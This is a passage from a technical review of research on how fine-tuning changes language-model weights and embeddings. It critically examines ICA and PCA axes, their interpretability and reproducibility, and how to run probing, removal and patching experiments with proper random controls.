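The size of a weight change also doesn't reliably predict its effect. *ZO-Act* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) writes a layer's output as XW, where each row of X is an input, so a change ΔW alters the output by XΔW. A small change that acts on the inputs' dominant direction can therefore alter the output much more than a large change that acts on a direction in which the inputs have almost no component.

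*Fine-tuning Happens in Tiny Subspaces* (Zhang, Liu and Shao, 2023) studies changes in a model's weights, but its result is easy to misread as one about embeddings. Zhang, Liu and Shao fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa normally and saved the weights after every pass through the data. From these checkpoints, they found the main directions in which each layer's roughly 7 million weights had moved. Then they started again from the original model and let each layer's weights change only along those directions, which left 32 degrees of freedom per layer, or 64 for MultiNLI. The table gives average scores over eight language tasks.

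| How the layers could change | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| All weights free | 82.13 | 85.43 |
| Directions from the earlier run | 81.21 | 84.40 |
| Same number of random directions | 72.54 | 71.13 |
| Frozen | 69.81 | 57.04 |

The result is less surprising given that the directions came from a successful run on the same task, and that the initial table of word vectors and the final classifier remained fully trainable. In a harder test with seven directions taken from other tasks, BERT averaged 76.47, compared with 70.82 for eight random directions, so some of the useful directions seem to be shared between tasks.

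None of this limits how many embedding dimensions change. For example, adding c to every diagonal entry of a square weight matrix involves only one adjustable number, c, but it changes the output by c times the input, and so in as many directions as the inputs span. The "outlier dimensions" in that paper are individual weights and aren't directly related to the outlier dimensions of an embedding.

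Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs*, studied the weights and activity of medical versions of Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Phi-3.5. They recorded which neurons were active in each layer when the models read medical papers. The patterns differed only slightly from those of the models they were fine-tuned from. The layers that differed most varied by model. In Llama the differences were concentrated in the last layers, in Qwen they rose and fell with depth, and in Phi they peaked early. They measured these differences with edit distance, which lets patterns line up after small shifts, so it can understate how many neurons switched on or off.

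Tanwar and colleagues measured how much of the change to each weight matrix lay in the original matrix's main output directions. In the medical Llama and Qwen models, the share was 75 to 99 percent for the attention matrices but only 20 to 28 percent for the "gate" and "up" matrices, which feed the neurons in each layer. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning adds new directions mainly in these two matrices.

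The shapes of the matrices may account for much of this contrast. In Llama 3 8B, the gate and up matrices each turn 4,096 numbers into 14,336, so their outputs can cover at most 29 percent of the 14,336 directions. A random change would have about 29 percent of its squared size within those directions, and the measured shares were 28 percent. (The paper's other figures imply that its shares refer to squared size.) For Qwen, the limit is 19 percent and the measured shares were 20 and 21 percent. The down matrix maps back to the smaller space, where the original outputs can cover every direction, and its share was 98 to 99 percent. In versions of Qwen trained on code and mathematics, the gate and up shares were 33 to 46 percent, so those changes did reinforce existing directions more than chance would predict.

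Even if the new directions are real, they lie in the space of each layer's neurons. The down matrix maps the neurons' activity to a vector that is added to the residual stream, so a new direction among the neurons is not necessarily a new direction in the embedding.

### Whether the main directions stay in place

Rajaee and Pilehvar left open whether fine-tuning puts task information into directions that were already strong. Comparing the directions before and after fine-tuning helps answer part of this question.

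Dong and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of Llama 3 8B for three passes over RTE, a task with two labels. At three depths, they compared the top r directions of the vectors entering a layer before training with the top r directions after it. Their overlap score is 1 if the two sets of directions span the same space. The score was close to 1 at every depth with r = 1, and slightly lower but still high with r = 32. Two random sets of 32 directions in a 4,096-dimensional space would score about 0.008.

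The result for r = 1 may have little to do with how texts differ, because the method as described doesn't centre the vectors, so the top direction can be close to their average. High overlap is also nearly guaranteed at the first layer, because its input has not passed through any other layers. The result for 32 directions in the middle and last layers is more informative, but it comes from one model and one task.

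*The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports similar stability after much broader training. It averaged a model's internal vectors while the model played each of several hundred roles, then applied PCA to the averages. In Gemma 2 27B, the components were nearly identical before and after training to follow instructions. Both versions processed the same responses, written by the instruction-trained one, so differences in the text could not affect the comparison. The procedure also centres the role averages within each model, so the comparison would not detect a shift common to all roles.

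## Whether the axes found can be interpreted and whether the model uses them

Comparing a model's vectors before and after fine-tuning can show which directions changed, but not what those directions represent or whether the model's output depends on them. People may be able to name an axis, a classifier may be able to predict a task from it, and the model may rely on it, but none of these guarantees the others. For example, Musil and Mareček (2024), in *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*, found an axis for the surnames of famous people called David, which is easy to name but would be useless for judging film reviews. An axis can also predict the task without the model using it, as the example of the ten copies of the verdict showed.

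### Axes that people can name

The main argument for ICA, which looks for axes whose values are as independent as possible, is that its axes often have a recognisable theme. Yamagiwa and colleagues ran ICA separately on fastText word embeddings in seven languages, with 50,000 words in each. The themes included first names, plants, and ships and the sea. A word tended to have large values on only a few axes. In another set of English embeddings, for example, "ferrari" had high values on an axis for cars and on one for Italian things.

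They then used translated words to pair the axes of different languages by correlation. The ICA axes matched clearly, while PCA axes paired the same way matched poorly, so the pairing alone can't explain the ICA match. ICA axes from BERT and from five image models also resembled those of English fastText.

The match is far from complete, though. The table gives the percentage of English words whose translation ranked first in a comparison across languages. Each figure is an average over five target languages, and the two columns show results for separate collections of fastText embeddings.

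| Method | 157-language collection | MUSE collection |
|---|---|---|
| Paired PCA axes | 0.92 | 2.13 |
| Paired ICA axes | 19.48 | 43.27 |
| Best map trained on word pairs | 84.95 | 78.91 |

Yamagiwa and colleagues suggest that ICA did better on MUSE because the embeddings were already aligned across languages. This seems unlikely, because the alignment was a linear map and ICA's whitening step undoes linear maps. When they randomly rotated and rescaled the MUSE embeddings, ICA's score changed only from 43.27 to 43.31.

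They also tested how few values a word needs by keeping its largest ones and setting the rest to zero. ICA did best on average over 14 analogy tasks and six word-similarity tasks. However, this differs from the usual keep-only test because each word keeps a different set of axes. A task can therefore need many axes even when each word needs only a few. For example, if each of 300 words had its own axis, every word would need only one, but the vocabulary would need all 300.

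The word-intruder test measures whether an axis has a theme. Musil and Mareček took 512-dimensional word2vec embeddings and listed the four words with the most extreme values at each end of every axis. They added to each list an intruder, a word that was extreme on some other axis, and asked three people to spot it. For example, "hamster" would be easy to spot among "windows", "linux", "unix" and "os" (adapted from Yamagiwa and colleagues). There were 1,024 questions, and guessing would get 20 percent of them right. Musil and Mareček also gave such questions to language models.

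| Who looked for the intruder | Raw dimensions | PCA axes | ICA axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 31% | not tested | 42% |
| GPT-3.5 | 28% | 27% | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 27% | not tested | 51% |

The ICA scores are better than they look, because most ICA axes have a theme at only one end. Musil and Mareček put the practical ceiling at about 50 percent. Assuming people guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew it for about 276 ends of ICA axes and 141 ends of raw dimensions. If each ICA axis had at most one readable end, those 276 ends would belong to slightly more than half of the 512 axes.

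Yamagiwa and colleagues ran a version of the word intrusion test without human judges. They divided the intruder's distance from an axis's top words by the distance among those top words, so a ratio of 1 means the intruder doesn't stand out. ICA scored 1.57, PCA 1.13 and ZCA 1.04. All three sets of embeddings were whitened.

These are mostly fixed word vectors, but the finding extends to newer models. Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, applied ICA to the internal vectors of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B. Expert annotators labelled 142 of 150 randomly chosen components, 127 of them with high confidence. A second expert wrote new sentences to test those 127 labels and fully supported 121. One component, labelled "after", had a value of about −22 at that word in two test sentences, but only −1 with "when" in its place. *Beyond the Vocabulary* (2026) reports ICA axes for objects, positions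 and colours in the language-model part of a vision-language model.

Liu and Han's audit covered only ICA components on which the algorithm had converged, so it doesn't show how many random directions or PCA axes the same experts could have labelled. That matters because people are good at finding themes. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) cites Heap and colleagues, who found that SAE features got similar interpretability scores in trained transformers and in transformers with random weights. A feature may therefore be easy to name partly because of the input text rather than anything the model has learned.

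### Whether the same axes come back

ICA's search starts from random values, so two runs on the same embeddings can return different axes. Musil and Mareček compared two runs and found that a large proportion of the components in one had a single strongly correlated counterpart in the other. Li, Matsuda and Yanaka (2024), in *Exploring Intra and Inter-language Consistency in Embeddings with ICA*, measured this more carefully by running ICA ten times on 300-dimensional fastText embeddings and sorting the components into 300 clusters. They scored each cluster by the average similarity of its members to one another minus their average similarity to components outside the cluster, so an axis that was identical in every run would score close to 1.

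Only 118 of the 300 English clusters, 104 of the Chinese and 64 of the Japanese scored above 0.8. The cut-off is a judgement call, but on this evidence most ICA axes are not reliably reproducible.

They then compared 118 components from each language. About a third (120 of 354) fell into groups that spanned languages, and 26 of the 47 groups included all three languages. To reach 118 per language, they included 54 Japanese and 14 Chinese components below the cut-off, so the share may be higher among the reliable components.

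Five people who knew all three languages judged whether the grouped axes had similar meanings. Li and colleagues conclude from a kappa of 0.364 that the axes agree fairly well with human judgement. But kappa measures how far the judges agreed with one another beyond chance, not how far they agreed with the groupings. If all five judges rejected the same half of the groups and accepted the rest, kappa would be 1. The reported chance agreement of 0.531 implies that the judges said yes either about 62 percent of the time or about 38 percent, and we can't tell which from the paper's summary figures.

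A further difficulty is that the algorithm may not converge on language-model embeddings. Li and colleagues tried contextual embeddings from BERT, but the algorithm did not converge, which they attributed to having too little text. Even with a million vectors per layer, Liu and Han found that ordinary ICA converged in only 2 of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers. Scaling every vector to length 1 raised this to 8, and accepting layers in which 95 percent of the components had converged raised it to 10. The scaling discards the vectors' lengths, so these axes describe slightly different data from the raw embeddings.

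This makes before-and-after comparisons risky. Suppose a researcher runs ICA once on the original model and once on the fine-tuned one, and an axis for film criticism appears only in the second run. Fine-tuning might have produced the axis, or ICA might find it in some runs and miss it in others. Repeating ICA several times on each model would show how much the axes vary between runs on the same model.

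Even reproducible components are not fully independent. Oyama and colleagues found that axes with related meanings tend to be more dependent on each other. An axis for DNA and one for acids had a dependence score of 2.32, where 1 means independence, mainly because words such as "ribose" are high on both. They also asked GPT-4o mini whether a given axis was closer in meaning to its most dependent partner or to an axis with little dependence on it. It chose the most dependent partner 69 percent of the time and the other axis 27 percent.

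Tests that remove one ICA axis at a time are weaker because related axes can carry some of the same information. For example, "Demeter" is high on both an axis for Greece and an axis for gods, so with the first deleted, the second still strongly suggests that the word is Greek. A small drop in performance might mean only that the model can get the information it needs from a related axis.

### Concentrated differences and benchmark scores

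A nameable axis need not help with a task. Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance*, looked for a link between ICA axes and performance in 25 embedding models. Their data came in pairs, such as a sentence and its translation or a question and its answer. For each model they fitted ICA with 32 components to both sides together, subtracted one member of each pair from the other, and averaged the absolute difference on each axis. The Gini coefficient, better known as a measure of income inequality, then summarised how unequal the 32 averages x were:

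G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| ÷ (2 · 32² · mean of x).

G is 0 if the pairs differ equally on every axis and 31/32 if they differ on only one. The table shows how well the ranking of models by G matched their ranking by benchmark score, using Spearman's correlation. The last column replaces G with the overlap between the ten nearest neighbours of each member of a pair, a measure that involves no axes. All the figures are for texts without added instructions.

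| Task | G, 32 components | G, 64 components | Neighbour overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, 10 languages | 0.80 to 0.95 | 0.84 to 0.94 | 0.89 to 0.97 |
| Science questions | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Contradiction, 4 languages | 0.41 to 0.71 | 0.27 to 0.61 | −0.23 to 0.39 |
| Web questions, 13 languages | −0.16 to 0.76 | −0.55 to 0.75 | 0.62 to 0.95 |
| Summaries | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.64 |

The link is strong for translation and science questions and absent for summaries. For web questions, it depends on the language and the number of components. In Bulgarian, the correlation is 0.29 with 32 components and −0.48 with 64. That test covered only 18 models, so values between about −0.47 and 0.47 could easily be due to chance, but the change of sign is still a reason not to treat G as a general measure of quality.

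The translation result need not conflict with the word-meaning experiments, in which Aida and Bollegala found ICA weaker than PCA, because a high G doesn't mean that one axis holds the information needed for the task. In the translation data, the axis on which pairs differ most appears to encode the language, which a model has to ignore to match sentences by meaning.

A made-up example shows how G can rise anyway. Half the texts are English and half French, and one axis separates them perfectly. ICA gives every axis a variance of 1, so the two languages sit at 1 and −1, and every translation pair differs by 2 on that axis. In a weak model, translations also differ by 0.9 on each of the other 31 axes, and G is 0.04. In a strong model, they differ by only 0.2 on each of those axes, and G is 0.21. G is higher in the strong model because translations are more similar on the other 31 axes, while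 the language axis is unchanged. The rise in G is therefore weak evidence of how many axes carry meaning.

A control by Myntti and colleagues fits this account. They recomputed G after shuffling the translations, which paired each English sentence with an unrelated one. For Greek, the correlation with performance fell from 0.904 to 0.218, and all the models had similar values of G. If the values in the example are roughly Gaussian, two unrelated sentences would differ by about 1.1 on each of the other axes in either model, so G would be about 0.02 for both.

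The 32 components also cover only part of each embedding, because the standard software first keeps the 32 principal components with the most variance and discards the others. Myntti and colleagues chose small numbers because larger ones gave no clear peak or failed to converge. Aida and Bollegala, by contrast, let distances depend on up to 1,024 axes.

The correlations also don't show that fine-tuning concentrated anything. The study compared finished embedding models with one another, not with the models they were trained from. The embedding models differ in size, training data and languages, and some do badly at translation because they are English-only. Myntti and colleagues describe their analysis as correlational and propose training models with an explicit structure-preserving objective to test for a cause. An easier first step would be to compute G for one model before and after contrastive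 training.

I am more sceptical of their supporting claim that Finnish translation relies on one or two dimensions in a Llama-based model. Their evidence is that one raw dimension has by far the largest weight in the axis that separates Finnish from English. But a raw dimension with small values needs a large weight to contribute much to an axis with a variance of 1. The weight describes how ICA computes the axis, and they did not remove the dimension to see whether translation got worse.

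### Why removal needs many random controls

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites earlier removal experiments in which a probe's accuracy on a property did not predict how much the task depended on that property. But removal experiments can also mislead. In *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023) found several ways this can happen by choosing a task in which they knew what the model ought to use.

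The task was to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs only in a noun. "She owns a poodle" implies "She owns a dog", but "She doesn't own a dog" implies "She doesn't own a poodle". The answer depends only on how the nouns are related and whether the context preserves or reverses the direction of inference. Rozanova and colleagues trained a linear probe to read one of these two facts from the final CLS vector, removed the directions it used, and repeated this with new probes until they did no better than guessing. They then gave the altered vectors to the model's own classifier.

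In one fine-tuned RoBERTa model, accuracy was 79.79 percent before anything was removed. Removing the relation between the nouns changed it by 0.06 points, removing the direction of inference by −0.09, and removing both by 0.32. Even removing the correct answer lowered accuracy by only 1.57 points. In a second version of the model, removing the answer lowered accuracy by 16.53 points, so the method sometimes has an effect.

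The first model's result more likely means that the removal was incomplete than that the model doesn't use the only two facts that determine the answer. If the model's classifier is linear and still right 78 percent of the time, a linear probe could also have read the answer, and the procedure missed it. Rozanova and colleagues assume a linear classifier, but RoBERTa's usual one has a nonlinear layer before the final linear one. If they altered the vector before that layer, the classifier could also have used information that no linear probe can recover.

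They got clearer results by reversing the test and keeping only the directions the probes had found. Accuracy then rose quickly for the answer, for the two facts combined and for the relation between the nouns. For the direction of inference, it rose barely faster than with random directions.

Surprisingly, as few as three random directions could match the accuracy of the full vector, though other random draws did far worse. This could happen if fine-tuning has pushed the classes far apart along one line. Almost every direction has some component along that line, so the classes can stay separate on a random direction, but whether the model's classifier can still tell them apart depends on which directions are drawn. A researcher who compares a chosen set of directions with a single random set could therefore find the chosen set ordinary or special, depending on how well that random set happened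 to perform.

*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) shows the value of using more controls. Pushing a model's internal vectors along a hand-built direction switched its answer 48 percent of the time, and repeated runs gave similar results. But 20 random directions of the same size switched it between 16 and 58 percent of the time, so the hand-built direction's effect was within the range of the random ones. In another version of the test, a direction trained for the purpose switched the answer 88 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for a random one.

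The removal method matters as much as the number of draws. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compares the repeated-probe method with two methods that delete far fewer directions. The table gives BERT's word-prediction accuracy after one property is removed and after a matching random removal. Without any removal, accuracy was 56.98 percent.

| Removal method | Property removed | Random control |
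|---|---|---|
| Repeated probes | 16.96 | 9.24 |
| Mean projection | 44.61 | 56.70 |
| LEACE | 48.20 | 56.54 |

With repeated probes, random removal did more damage than removing the property, which would suggest that BERT does not particularly rely on the property. Methods that delete less suggest that it does. Repeated probing deleted so much that the random control no longer worked as a baseline.

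### Locating a feature that fine-tuning taught

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a model on film reviews and finds that the reviews can be classified with 93 percent accuracy from ten ICA axes. The researcher has to rule out several more ordinary explanations before concluding that fine-tuning put the sentiment information on those axes.

The verdict may have been just as easy to read before fine-tuning. Running the same test on the pre-trained model can check this in two ways. Fitting new axes to that model shows whether any ten axes of that kind would have sufficed, while reusing the fine-tuned model's axes shows whether those particular directions already held the verdict. If fine-tuning moved the verdict from one set of ten directions to another, only the second test would show a change.

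The number ten may also depend on the coordinate system. Repeating the test with raw dimensions, PCA axes and a random rotation would show whether the verdict is concentrated in a few dimensions in every coordinate system or only in ICA's. If the test uses distances, the comparison also needs whitened PCA to rule out an effect of ICA's rescaling.

The axes may also be redundant, so that any ten might score as well. Drawing many random sets of ten from each kind of axis and reporting the full range of scores would test this. Twenty draws are barely enough, because an ordinary set would beat all twenty about once in 21 attempts.

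An axis can also look informative by luck. If a researcher uses the same 200 reviews to score 768 axes that carry no information about the verdict, the best axis will typically be right about 62 percent of the time on those reviews and 50 percent of the time on new ones. Choosing axes on one set of reviews and scoring them on another removes this advantage. The sparse-probing test that Liu and Han used does this by ranking components on training texts and scoring a probe on separate ones. ICA beat PCA on this test in all three of their models and was competitive with SAEs. That result is better evidence that ICA's axes are useful than the fact that people can label them.

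An axis that passes all these checks predicts the task, but the model may not use it. To find out, the researcher has to change the vector and run the rest of the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* distinguishes removing information, which tests whether a behaviour depends on it, from activation patching, which copies in a value from another run and tests whether the information is enough to produce the behaviour. For a feature learned in fine-tuning, a natural patch is to replace the fine-tuned model's value on the axis with the original model's value for the same review. If the fine-tuned model then loses its new skill, and patches of the same size along random directions have little effect, the model was relying on something that training had changed along that axis. If the patch has no effect, the axis may be unused, or another copy of the verdict may have compensated, so the researcher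 should also patch related axes together.

An intervention on an axis shows that the model uses it only if the model's output changes. Liu and Han found that deleting a few ICA components disrupted one topic more selectively than deleting the same number of SAE features. They measured the disruption in separately trained probes, so the test shows that the components separate topics but not that the language model uses them.

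A sentence encoder's final embedding is its output, so whether an axis of that embedding is "used" depends on whether people compare embeddings by cosine similarity or train a classifier on them. The encoder itself can rely on a direction only at an earlier layer, where later layers can still compute with it.
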